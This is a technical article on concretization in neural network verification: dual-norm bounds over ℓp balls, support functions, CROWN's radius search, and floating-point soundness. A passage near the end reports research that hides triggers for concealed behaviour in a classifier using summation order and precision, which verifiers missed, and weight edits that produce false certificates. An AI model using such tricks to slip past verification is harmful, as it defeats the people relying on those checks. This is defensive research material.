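# Concretizing linear network bounds over ℓp balls and other input perturbation sets

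## What concretization computes and where it is used

Neural network verification means proving, by calculation, that a network behaves as intended on every input in some region, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. The standard case is an image classifier, which takes a vector x of pixel values, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. An attacker can often flip this prediction with pixel changes too small for a person to see. The verifier therefore takes a correctly classified image x0 and a perturbation set S, which contains every altered version of x0 that the guarantee has to cover, and tries to prove that the prediction is the same for every image in S. The most common S lets every pixel change by at most some ε. S could also contain all images that differ from x0 in three pixels, all small rotations of x0, or, for a text classifier,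 all sentences that can be made by swapping in synonyms.

The proof uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. If the margin against every other class stays positive throughout S, the label cannot change. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness by this condition and notes that deciding it exactly is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, y). Verifiers that have to scale therefore compute a lower bound on the smallest margin. A positive bound completes the proof, but a negative one is inconclusive because S may contain a real attack or the bound may be too loose.

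CROWN, the algorithm that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, gets such a number in two stages. The first stage encloses every nonlinear unit between straight lines and combines these lines, layer by layer, into two functions of the input:

a_L·x + b_L ≤ f(x) ≤ a_U·x + b_U for every x in S.

Here f is the quantity of interest, such as a margin, and the two outer functions are its linear bounds (strictly, affine, because of the constants). The first stage produces a coefficient vector and a constant for each bound, and the second stage turns each pair into a number. How the first stage finds the coefficients does not matter here.

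Zhang and colleagues point out that it is better for the verifier to use the margin itself as f than to bound the correct score from below and the rival score from above, then subtract. Subtracting the two rows of the last weight matrix first makes the margin the output of the network. With separate bounds, the input that is worst for the correct score may differ from the input that is best for the rival, and an attacker cannot submit both at once.

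### Two optimization problems and one function

The name for the second stage comes from Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), whose *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* extended CROWN to arbitrary network structures. Concretization means solving

lower number = min of a_L·x + b_L over x in S,
upper number = max of a_U·x + b_U over x in S.

Both problems reduce to a single function. The support function of S is the largest value that a·x takes on S, seen as a function of the coefficients a:

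h(S, a) = max of a·x over x in S.

The upper number is then h(S, a_U) + b_U. The minimum of a·x is the negative of the maximum of −a·x, so the lower number is b_L − h(S, −a_L). Geometrically, h(S, a) is the value of a·x on a plane perpendicular to a that has been moved in the direction of a until it is about to leave S.

To handle a set S, a verifier thus needs little more than a routine that evaluates h(S, a). The library auto_LiRPA, which grew out of the work by Xu and colleagues, follows this design, so its propagation code does not have to change when S changes. auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* describes each kind of perturbation as a class with its own "concretize" method, which takes the clean input, the coefficients, and a sign for the lower or upper bound.

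One small example will serve for all the sets in the later sections. Take four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and suppose that the first stage has produced this lower bound on a margin:

a = (2, −3, 1, 0.5), b = 3.25, with centre x0 = (0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.5).

At the centre the bound equals 1.0 − 2.7 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 3.25 = 2.0. Concretization computes how far below 2.0 it can fall inside S. If the worst drop is less than 2.0, the margin is positive everywhere in S. The signs of the coefficients show that darkening pixels 1, 3 and 4 lowers the bound, as does brightening pixel 2. Pixel 2 has the largest coefficient in magnitude but can brighten by only 0.1 before it reaches full brightness, which will matter once S is restricted to valid pixel values.

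To isolate the effect of the last step, the example keeps a and b fixed while S changes. A real verifier would get different coefficients for each S, as explained below.

### Sets that are not convex

The definition does not require S to be convex, that is, to contain the whole segment between any two of its points. For example, S could be a finite list of images. If S is compact (closed and bounded), concretization gives the same bounds over S as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, because a linear function has the same minimum and maximum over both sets.

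The hull contains S, so the minimum over the hull cannot be higher than the minimum over S. It cannot be lower either, because every point of the hull is a weighted average of points of S, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The value of a linear function at a weighted average is the same weighted average of its values, and an average cannot be less than the smallest value in it. The same reasoning with the signs reversed covers the maximum. In the running example, suppose S contains only x0 and the image in which pixel 2 has risen to 1.0. The bound is 2.0 at x0 and 1.7 at the other image. On the segment between them it takes all the values in between, so the minimum is 1.7 with or without the segment.

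Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, rely on this fact for attacks that change only a few pixels, which form a set that is far from convex. Their method finds the exact extremes of the linear function over this set, without replacing it with a convex one. The obvious replacement is the bounding box, the smallest set of per-pixel intervals that contains S. When the attacker may pick any pixels, that box is the entire space of images, and no useful classifier assigns the same class to every image.

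Exact concretization of the linear function does not make the bounds on the network exact. Suppose, as in CROWN, that the first stage uses S only through the ranges of the hidden neurons, and that it computes those ranges by concretizing over S. Each range is then the same as the one for the hull of S, so the linear bounds built from these ranges also hold on the hull, and a positive result proves that the label is constant on the whole hull. The method therefore cannot certify S if the network misclassifies some weighted average of two images in S, even if that average is outside S and every concretization is exact. Splitting S into pieces with smaller hulls and verifying each piece separately can help.

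### Rules for building sets

Later sections build complicated perturbation sets from simple ones, and a few rules give the support function of the resulting set from those of the simpler sets. Le Guernic and Girard collect most of these rules in *Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems Using Support Functions* (2009), for the related problem of enclosing all the states a physical system can reach. The rule for products is in *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018).

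| Set | Largest value of the linear function | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Product S × T | h(S, a) + h(T, c), for coefficients (a, c) | Parts of the input that vary independently: add |
| Union S ∪ T | max of h(S, a) and h(T, a) | Take the worst |
| Linear image MS | h(S, Mᵀa) | Transpose the matrix and apply it to the coefficients |
| Minkowski sum S ⊕ T (every point of S plus every point of T) | h(S, a) + h(T, a) | Add |
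| Intersection S ∩ T | at most the smaller of h(S, a) and h(T, a) | No general closed form |

Shifting a set by x0 is a Minkowski sum with a single point, so it adds a·x0 to the support function. Scaling a set by a positive factor multiplies its support function by that factor. A ball of radius ε around x0 therefore has the support function a·x0 + ε·h(B, a), where B is the unit ball around the origin. For ℓp balls, h(B, a) is the dual norm of a.

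Intersections are harder to handle because the smaller of the two sets' support functions gives a valid upper bound that can be loose. For example, the maximum of x + 0.5y over the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1 is 1.5, at (1, 1). Over the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1.5, the maximum is also 1.5, at (1.5, 0). Neither point lies in the intersection of the two sets, where the maximum is 1.25, at (1, 0.5).

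For convex sets S and T, h(S ∩ T, a) equals the smallest value of h(S, a − w) + h(T, w) over all vectors w. *Extremality of Convex Sets with Some Applications* (2016) proves a version of this formula under a condition on how the sets overlap. For any x in both sets, a·x equals (a − w)·x + w·x, so every choice of w gives a valid upper bound, and a search for the best w can stop at any time without invalidating the proof. In the example, w = (0.5, 0) gives 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, the exact answer. Le Guernic and Girard dismiss the formula in a footnote as of no practical use for computation, which seems too harsh for verification. For reachability, *Flowpipe-guard intersection for reachability computations with support functions* similarly turns the intersection of a convex set with a constraint region into a convex minimization problem.

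The formula requires convexity. The convex hull of an intersection can be smaller than the intersection of the convex hulls, so the convex-hull fact does not justify replacing two non-convex sets with their hulls before intersecting them.

### At the output and at the hidden neurons

Concretization yields the final margin, but most concretizations happen earlier, inside the network, because the first stage cannot start without them.

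Relaxing a nonlinear unit means enclosing it between straight lines, and a relaxation is valid only on an interval. For a ReLU with input y, the pre-activation bounds l and u define this interval, so l ≤ y ≤ u. If l ≥ 0 the unit returns y, and if u ≤ 0 it returns 0. In both cases a single line is exact, and researchers call the neuron stable. If the interval straddles zero, Zhang and colleagues use the upper line u(y − l)/(u − l), which joins the two end points, and a lower line through the origin with slope 1 when u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise.

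To bound a neuron's pre-activation value y, a verifier can treat the neuron as if it were the output, compute linear bounds on y in terms of the input x, and concretize them over S. In the first hidden layer, y is exactly linear in x, so an exact concretization gives the exact interval. From the second layer on, the linear bounds include the relaxations of earlier layers, so the interval may not be exact. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives a compact formula for these intervals in α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that tunes the slopes of the lower lines. Let φ(c) be any valid lower bound on c·x over the values that the previous layer can output. A neuron with weights w and bias β then has the lower bound φ(w) + β and the upper bound −φ(−w) + β. Here −φ(−w) is an upper bound on the support function, evaluated at w, of the set of values that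 the previous layer can output.

Errors in concretization also affect the neurons that depend on the result. For example, a neuron whose input ranges over [0.1, 1.9] is stable, and its relaxation is exact. If a loose concretization, such as one over a bounding box much larger than S, returns [−0.9, 2.9], the interval contains zero and the relaxation is no longer exact. At y = 0.1, the ReLU returns 0.1 but the upper line is at 0.76. This slack enters the linear bounds of the neurons that depend on this one, widening their intervals and loosening their relaxations. An interval that is too narrow is a more serious error, because the lines may fail to enclose the ReLU on inputs that do occur, and the proof is then invalid. It is therefore always sound to replace S with a larger set, though this can loosen the bounds, but not with a smaller one.

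Because of the same feedback, the coefficients in a real verifier depend on S. Increasing the radius ε of a ball widens the pre-activation bounds, which changes the relaxations and therefore a and b. If the coefficients were fixed, the worst drop over the ball would be proportional to ε, and one could solve for the largest safe ε by hand. Since they change, Zhang and colleagues use a binary search and recompute the bounds of every layer for each ε they try.

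For m layers of n neurons each, CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ operations, since each layer needs its own pass back to the input. Salman and colleagues note that a practical network can have millions of neurons and hence millions of such sub-problems. Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs much less computation because it pushes one interval per neuron forward through the network and never forms linear functions of the input. However, it does not track how neurons depend on each other. For example, if two neurons both equal x, and x lies in [−1, 1], IBP bounds their difference by [−2, 2], whereas linear bounds give exactly 0.

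Many tools mix the two. Xu and colleagues describe a hybrid that uses IBP for the hidden neurons and linear bounds only for the output, and recommend it for training, where speed matters most. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), IBP runs first, and a CROWN pass starts from a hidden layer only if that layer has unstable neurons, because the relaxation is already exact for stable ones. The verifier α,β-CROWN instead spends more effort on the hidden layers. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), it optimizes the intermediate and final bounds jointly by gradient ascent. It also uses branch and bound, which splits unresolved problems into smaller ones. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that when the split is on the input, the propagation runs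 again on many sub-regions in parallel, and each sub-region is a new S to concretize over.

For these reasons, the running time of each concretization matters even though it is the last step of the calculation. For a network with a million hidden neurons and two bounds per neuron, a solver that takes one millisecond per bound and handles them one at a time needs more than half an hour for one pass over one image.

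## Closed forms for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls

Concretization over ℓp balls, the most common perturbation sets, needs no solver because a one-line formula gives the exact answer. The ℓp ball of radius ε around x0 contains every input x0 + δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε, where the norm ‖δ‖p, the p-th root of the sum of |δ_i|^p, measures the size of the change δ. Verifiers mostly use three norms. The ℓ∞ norm, the limiting case p = ∞, is the largest absolute change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

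Over such a ball,

minimum of a·x + b = a·x0 + b − ε‖a‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The maximum has a plus sign in front of ε. ‖a‖q is the dual norm, which differs from the ball's own norm unless p = 2. Bounds over an ℓ∞ ball use the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients, and bounds over an ℓ1 ball use their ℓ∞ norm.

### Hölder's inequality and the worst-case input

Writing x as x0 + δ splits the linear function into a·x0 + b, which the attacker cannot change, and a·δ, which the attacker wants to make as negative as possible. Hölder's inequality limits how far this can go:

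|a·δ| ≤ ‖a‖q ‖δ‖p.

Hölder's inequality, |a·δ| ≤ ‖a‖q‖δ‖p, is immediate for p = ∞, since the sum of the products |a_i||δ_i| is at most the largest |δ_i| times the sum of the |a_i|. The same argument with a and δ exchanged covers p = 1. For any p in between, we can scale both vectors so that ‖a‖q = ‖δ‖p = 1 and apply Young's inequality, st ≤ s^q/q + t^p/p for non-negative s and t, to each product |a_i||δ_i|. The products then add up to at most 1/q + 1/p = 1, and undoing the scaling gives Hölder's inequality. Inside the ball, ‖δ‖p ≤ ε, so a·δ ≥ −ε‖a‖q.

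So far this proves only that the formula is a valid lower bound. It is exact because one allowed change reaches it:

δ_i = −ε · sign(a_i) · (|a_i| / ‖a‖q)^(q−1).

Since (q − 1)p = q, this δ has ℓp norm ε, and a·δ = −ε‖a‖q. The exponent q − 1 determines how the attacker spreads the budget across pixels. The exponent is 0 for the ℓ∞ ball, so every pixel with a non-zero coefficient moves by the full ε. It is 1 for the ℓ2 ball, so each pixel moves in proportion to its coefficient. The exponent grows without limit as p approaches 1, and at p = 1 only the pixel with the largest coefficient in absolute value moves. If several pixels tie for the largest, any split of the budget among them gives the same result.

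The running example has a = (2, −3, 1, 0.5) and a value of 2.0 at the centre x0 = (0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.5). With ε = 0.3 the three balls give:

| Ball | Worst-case change δ | Drop | Lower number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | −ε·sign(a) = (−0.3, +0.3, −0.3, −0.3) | 0.3 × 6.5 = 1.95 | 0.05 |
| ℓ2 | −ε·a/‖a‖2 = (−0.16, +0.24, −0.08, −0.04) | 0.3 × 3.775 = 1.13 | 0.87 |
| ℓ1 | whole budget on pixel 2 = (0, +0.3, 0, 0) | 0.3 × 3 = 0.90 | 1.10 |

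All three numbers are positive, though the ℓ∞ result is close to failing. The numbers increase from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 to ℓ1 because, at equal ε, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. Comparing norms at the same ε therefore compares sets of very different sizes. All three worst-case changes push pixel 2 from 0.9 to above full brightness, so restricting the balls to the valid pixel range would raise every number in the last column.

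Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, run the real network on the worst-case input and measure the gap between the resulting margin and the bound. The true minimum over the ball must lie between these two values. If the ℓ∞ worst-case input in the example had a real margin of 0.4, the true minimum would be between 0.05 and 0.4. If the real margin were negative, the input would be an actual attack. Zhu and colleagues add the gap to the training loss to make the network easier to verify, although they found it more effective to penalize the differences at the hidden neurons.

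### Corollary 3.3 and the largest provable radius

Zhang and colleagues state the formula for CROWN as Corollary 3.3. For a network with m layers, their lower number is

γ = Ω⁽⁰⁾·x0 + Σ_k Ω⁽ᵏ⁾(b⁽ᵏ⁾ + Θ⁽ᵏ⁾) − ε‖Ω⁽⁰⁾‖q.

The row Ω⁽⁰⁾ is the coefficient vector a, and the sum over the layers k is the constant b. The sum includes each layer's bias b⁽ᵏ⁾ and the offsets Θ⁽ᵏ⁾ of the lines that enclose its neurons, multiplied by the coefficients Ω⁽ᵏ⁾ that the backward pass has computed at that layer. The proof shifts and scales the ball to the unit ball around the origin, where the largest value of a·y is by definition the dual norm of a.

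The relaxed problem, which has a variable for every hidden neuron, can also be solved with a linear programming solver instead of by substituting backward and applying the formula. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) proves that the solver gives no tighter bound if three conditions hold: each neuron has one lower and one upper line, the solver uses the same lines as CROWN, and all the bounds in the calculation share those lines. Without the last condition, the two methods can give different numbers. *Fastened CROWN* exploits this by choosing the best lines in earlier layers separately for each neuron, which tightens the result. No method can improve on the last step once a and b are fixed, so any improvement has to come from the coefficients.

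Users often want the largest radius that the verifier can prove. If the coefficients were fixed, setting a·x0 + b − ε‖a‖q to zero would give this radius as ε = (a·x0 + b)/‖a‖q, which is the ℓp distance from x0 to the plane where the linear bound vanishes. For the running example, the ℓ∞ radius would be 2.0/6.5 = 0.31. For a network, this calculation is wrong, not just imprecise, because the coefficients change with ε, as noted earlier.

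For the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x − 0.5) with centre x0 = 0, the ReLU returns 0 on every allowed input when ε ≤ 0.5. The lower bound is then the constant 1, and the shortcut would give an infinite radius. At ε = 1, the ReLU's input ranges over [−1.5, 0.5], and the upper line for the ReLU gives the lower bound 0.75 − 0.25x, which has the correct minimum of 0.5 over the ball. The shortcut gives a radius of 0.75/0.25 = 3, which is too large because f reaches zero at x = 1.5 and is negative beyond that. The bound 0.75 − 0.25x is valid only for x in [−1, 1], the range for which CROWN computed it.

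This is why Zhang and colleagues need their binary search over ε. They run it once for each rival class, and the smallest radius holds against all of them. In the small network above, CROWN's bound at any ε above 0.5 is 1.5 − ε, so the search would converge to the true radius of 1.5. Ten halvings narrow the initial range of ε about a thousandfold and take ten times as much computation as one certificate.

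A binary search is sure to find the largest provable radius only if the lower bound never rises as ε grows, and CROWN does not guarantee this. The bound can jump upward when the lower line of an unstable ReLU switches between slope 0 and slope 1. The search may then settle on a smaller radius than necessary, though every radius it accepts still has a valid proof.

### What CROWN proved in 2018

Zhang and colleagues ran this search on 100 test images per network, excluding those the network misclassified, and chose a rival class at random for each image. The table gives their average radii for two networks, one trained on MNIST's handwritten digits (784 pixels) and one on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs (3,072 values). It also gives the average size of the smallest successful change that attack algorithms found.

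| Network | Norm | Provable radius | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | ℓ1 | 1.882 | 17.2 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.228 | 1.89 |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.00997 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | ℓ1 | 1.091 | 22.2 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.0750 | 0.973 |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.00169 | 0.0218 |

These radii were 19% to 26% larger than those of Fast-Lin, the method that CROWN generalizes. They are now of historical interest, since later verifiers such as α,β-CROWN tune the relaxations and split the problem. In the table, the distance to the nearest known attack is 8 to 20 times the radius that plain CROWN certified, depending on the network and the norm.

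The radii for the three norms differ by orders of magnitude, mostly because of the dual norms. With fixed coefficients, the ratio of the ℓ2 radius to the ℓ∞ radius would be ‖a‖1/‖a‖2. This ratio ranges from 1, when only one coefficient is nonzero, to √n, when all n coefficients have the same magnitude. For independent Gaussian coefficients with mean zero, the average magnitude is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, so the ratio is close to √(2n/π), which is 22.3 for MNIST and 44.2 for CIFAR-10. The ratios of the average radii in the table are 22.9 and 44.4.

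Zhang and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it is only a rough check because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratios for each image, and ignores that a changes with the ball. Their smaller MNIST networks fit less well, with ratios of 20.4 for two layers and 19.7 for three. But the same assumption closely predicts the ratio of the ℓ1 radius to the ℓ2 radius. The largest of 784 Gaussian coefficients is typically about 3.4 standard deviations, which gives a ratio of about 8.3 for MNIST, and the corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is about 14.9. The table gives 8.25 and 14.55. These figures suggest that the weight is spread over most of the image and not concentrated on a few pixels, though they do not prove that the coefficients are Gaussian.

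Concretizing directly for the norm of interest can certify a much larger radius. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 0.00997 also covers the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, because that ball fits inside the ℓ∞ ball. The direct ℓ2 calculation covers a radius almost 23 times as large, though it is still loose because of the hidden layers.

### Stretched, sheared and combined balls

Many other sets are linear images of a ball. Suppose the allowed inputs are x0 + Mz, where M is a fixed matrix and z ranges over the unit ℓp ball. By the rule for linear images, the largest drop is ‖Mᵀa‖q. A verifier can get the same number by placing M in front of the network as an extra linear layer and perturbing z, because linear bounds propagate exactly through linear layers.

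A diagonal M gives each pixel its own radius ε_i. For the ℓ∞ norm, the drop is then the sum of ε_i|a_i|. Setting a radius to zero keeps that pixel fixed. If the attacker in the running example cannot change pixel 2 but can change each of the others by up to 0.3, the drop is 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05 and the lower number is 0.95.

With p = 2 and a general M, the set is an ellipsoid and the drop is √(aᵀPa), where P = MMᵀ. This form suits perturbations correlated across pixels. Suppose the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.3 is deformed so that pixels 1 and 2 tend to brighten and darken together, with a correlation of 0.8. Then aᵀPa equals 0.09 × (14.25 − 9.6), where the 9.6 is subtracted because the coefficients 2 and −3 have opposite signs. Changes that move both pixels in the same direction partly cancel in the margin, so the drop shrinks from 1.13 to 0.65 and the lower number rises from 0.87 to 1.35.

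With p = ∞ the set is a zonotope, the image of a box under a matrix. Each column g_j of M, called a generator, can be added to the input with any coefficient between −1 and 1, independently of the other generators. The drop is the sum of |a·g_j| over all generators. For example, let one generator change all four pixels together by up to 0.3, and let four more change each pixel separately by up to 0.05. The shared change contributes 0.3 × |2 − 3 + 1 + 0.5| = 0.15 and the separate changes contribute 0.05 × 6.5 = 0.325, so the lower bound is 1.525. The bounding box of this zonotope lets each pixel move by 0.35 independently, so it loses the constraint that the large change is shared. Over the box the lower bound is −0.275, and the proof fails.

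Text and time series call for another combination, in which every word vector or time step has its own ball. Xu and colleagues build this into their framework by giving each input node of the network its own set and treating unperturbed nodes as sets with one element. Their framework also accepts the network's weights as perturbed inputs, each with its own ball. The rule for products applies, and the drops add up:

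total drop = Σ_t ε_t‖a_t‖q,

where a_t is the part of a that belongs to word t. If pixels 1 and 2 of the running example form one "word" and pixels 3 and 4 another, each with an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.3, the drop is 0.3 × (3.61 + 1.12) = 1.42 and the lower number is 0.58. This lies between the ℓ2 result of 0.87, where all four pixels share one budget, and the ℓ∞ result of 0.05, where each pixel has its own. More generally, one can measure each word's change in the ℓp norm and then limit the ℓr norm of the resulting list of sizes. Applying Hölder's inequality twice shows that the dual norm takes the ℓq norm of each a_t and then the ℓs norm of that list, with 1/r + 1/s = 1.

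### The union of an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ ball

A user may want protection against both a few large changes and many small ones. If S is the union of an ℓ1 ball of radius ε1 and an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞, the drop is the larger of ε1‖a‖∞ and ε∞‖a‖1. With ε1 = 0.3 and ε∞ = 0.15, these are 0.90 and 0.975 in the running example, so the lower bound over S is 1.025.

The linear bound has the same minimum over the convex hull of this union, and the hull is much larger than the two balls. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, calculate how large an ℓp ball fits inside it. When ε1 lies between ε∞ and n·ε∞, so that neither ball contains the other, the radius is

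r = ε1 / (ε1/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞.

Support functions give a short derivation. The ℓp ball of radius r fits inside the hull exactly when, for every a, r‖a‖q is at most the larger of ε1‖a‖∞ and ε∞‖a‖1. We can scale a so that the larger of the two is 1. Then each coefficient has magnitude at most 1/ε1, and the magnitudes sum to at most 1/ε∞. The tightest condition on r comes from the a with the largest ‖a‖q. This vector has as many coefficients as possible of magnitude 1/ε1, which is ⌊ε1/ε∞⌋ of them, plus one of magnitude α/ε1. Setting r = 1/‖a‖q for this vector gives the formula.

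When ε1/ε∞ is a whole number, the largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull has radius √(ε1·ε∞), regardless of the number of pixels. For ε1 = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, this radius is 0.316, while the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union has a radius of only 0.105 on an MNIST image. Croce and Hein find that the hull's radius can be up to about 3.8 times the union's for 784 inputs and 5.3 times for 3,072.

They apply the result inside regions where a ReLU network is exactly linear, and they train networks to make those regions large. CROWN can be run once over the union of the two balls or separately on each ball. The single run must also concretize every hidden range over the union. If it succeeds, it proves the label for the whole hull, including the intermediate ℓ2 ball, with no extra computation. Separate runs can use tighter coefficients for each ball and may succeed where the joint run fails, but they prove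 nothing about points outside the two balls.

### The cost of the last step

Evaluating the formula takes one pass over the coefficients for any of the three norms. For a layer of 1,024 neurons and an image of 784 pixels, the lower bounds have about 800,000 coefficients. The matrix product that propagates these bounds back through the first hidden layer needs about 820 million multiplications, and every further layer adds another product. Concretization therefore takes about a thousandth of the computation of a single propagation step.

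Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, likewise identify backward substitution as the main bottleneck. Their verifier, GPUPoly, concretizes at every layer on the way back, not just at the input. At each layer it evaluates the current linear function over the intervals of that layer's neurons, which is the ℓ∞ formula with unequal radii, and it keeps the tightest bound found. In a convolutional network, an early neuron depends on only a small patch of the image, so most of its coefficients are zero and GPUPoly skips them. GPUPoly verified an image on a 34-layer network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds.

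The formula is also easy to differentiate. Wherever the norm is smooth, the derivative of the lower bound with respect to a is the worst-case input x0 + δ. Gradient descent can therefore raise the certified margin directly during training, as Xu and colleagues do.

### Rounding

Everything so far assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits and a 64-bit one has 53, and by default each operation rounds to the nearest available number. If rounding makes ‖a‖q slightly too small, the lower bound is too high and the proof is invalid.

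Arithmetic with three decimal digits shows how rounding can invalidate a bound. In the running example, ‖a‖2 is 3.7749, which rounds to 3.77. Multiplying by 0.3 gives a drop of 1.131, which rounds to 1.13, so the computed lower bound is 0.870. This is invalid because the true minimum is 0.8675. Directed rounding keeps the bound valid by rounding every operation in the safe direction. The norm rounds up to 3.78 and the drop rounds up to 1.14, which gives a valid bound of 0.860, slightly lower than necessary. Processors support directed rounding in hardware.

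Propagation also introduces rounding errors, so the computed coefficients are inexact. The verifier has to keep an interval for each a_i, use the largest possible |a_i| in the norm, and use the smallest possible value of a·x0 + b at the centre. GPUPoly does all its calculations in this kind of interval arithmetic. Müller and colleagues had to write their own GPU code for it because standard matrix-product libraries do not support it.

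Attackers can exploit very small rounding errors. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked linear classifiers, for which the distance formula |w·x + b|/‖w‖2 is exact in real arithmetic. They moved the input by the computed radius in the worst-case direction and then tried neighbouring floating-point values. This broke more than half of the certificates of random linear classifiers, and up to 23% of those of a linear classifier on MNIST. In these tests the size of the perturbation was itself rounded. With a rigorous upper bound on the size, the success rates were lower but not zero. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a reliable defence, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Jin and colleagues still broke some certificates after subtracting 0.1, and they recommend interval arithmetic instead.

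Directed rounding makes the computed bound valid for the ideal network, which uses real numbers. The deployed network also rounds, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this difference can matter. Floating-point sums depend on the order of the terms, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and the batch size. For example, adding 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 512, and interval arithmetic in the same order returns exactly [512, 512]. If 2^53 comes first and −2^53 stays last, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0, which is outside the interval.

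Szász and colleagues used sums of this kind as triggers for hidden behaviour in an MNIST network, and they built another trigger that detects whether the network runs in 32 or 64 bits. All eight verifiers they tested, including β-CROWN and DeepPoly, missed the precision trigger and the hardest order trigger, although none of the ordinary computing environments in the study activated that order trigger. A verifier that models the exact order, precision and rounding of a deterministic deployment would be sound, but few deployments are predictable enough for this.

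A classical bound limits the error from summing n numbers, in any order, to at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their magnitudes, where u is 2^−53 in 64-bit arithmetic. For the 514 terms above, this allowance is about 1,026, and an interval widened by that much does contain 0. The interval can be wider than necessary, because the allowance has to cover the worst order even if that order never occurs.

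Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, builds a full certificate on error bounds for the network as it runs in floating point. The method is simpler than CROWN. It starts with the margin at x0 and subtracts two terms. The first is ε times a single constant that bounds how fast the margin can change anywhere. The second bounds how far rounding can move the outputs for any input in the ball.

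How much this matters depends on who made the network. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates from a real-arithmetic certifier only at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, which are far too small to matter in practice. An adversary who controls the weights can cause false certificates at the standard radii. Murray did this by adding a bias of one million to each neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer, which leaves the certificates almost unchanged in real arithmetic but greatly amplifies the rounding errors. At least 24 of 9,549 certificates for the altered MNIST network were false, as were 7.9% of those for the altered CIFAR-10 network.

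Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations, but Szász and colleagues say that CROWN-type verifiers evaluate the final formula in interval arithmetic. The CROWN tools run on standard libraries, and Müller and colleagues remark that such libraries rule out interval arithmetic, which fits Murray's account better.

Another approach is to verify the network's code, including its floating-point operations, with general software verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight of them on 912 tasks. Without extra models of the mathematical library functions, ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 162 tasks, running out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 but reported 121 violations that do not exist.

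For verifiers that propagate linear bounds, the effect of accounting for rounding depends heavily on the number format. Murray measured the share of test images that GPUPoly both certifies and classifies correctly. On a CIFAR-10 network, this was 41.3% in real arithmetic and 0.02% with GPUPoly's own 32-bit analysis. A more lenient version, which allows for only part of the rounding error, reached 3.0%. The analysis adds an allowance for rounding to every product in the propagation, and these allowances compound from layer to layer. On MNIST the drop was much smaller, from 97.1% to 90.5%. When both the network and the analysis use 64 bits, GPUPoly certifies exactly the same images as in real arithmetic.

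## Why ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls lose tightness at the hidden layers

The dual-norm formula gives the exact minimum of a linear function over an ℓ2 ball, yet verifiers that use it as their last step can fail on almost every image. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for α-CROWN on ConvLarge, a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, using ℓ2 balls of radius 8/255. α-CROWN verified 2.5% of the test images, meaning that the network classified them correctly and the proof succeeded. Attacks failed on 72.5%, which is the most any verifier could reach. A much cruder method that multiplies one number per layer verified 47.5%. Since the last step is exact, α-CROWN must lose tightness earlier, where it bounds the ReLUs between straight lines.

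### A relaxation that has to hold on a box

Two neurons are enough to show the loss. Take f(x) = −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2), with x in the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around the origin. Each input ranges over [−1, 1], and on that interval the upper line for the ReLU is (y + 1)/2. The linear lower bound is therefore

f(x) ≥ −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 1.

Exact concretization subtracts the ℓ2 norm of (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.707, and returns −1.707. The true minimum is −1.414, at x1 = x2 = 0.707.

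Each step is as good as it can be on its own: the intervals are exact, the line is the lowest one that lies above the ReLU on its interval, and the last step is exact. But CROWN builds the linear bound from the two intervals alone, so the bound has to hold for every combination of values in them. At one such combination, the corner (1, 1), f and the linear bound are both −2, so raising the bound's constant would make it invalid there. That corner is 1.414 away from the origin, which is outside the ball, so no allowed input reaches it.

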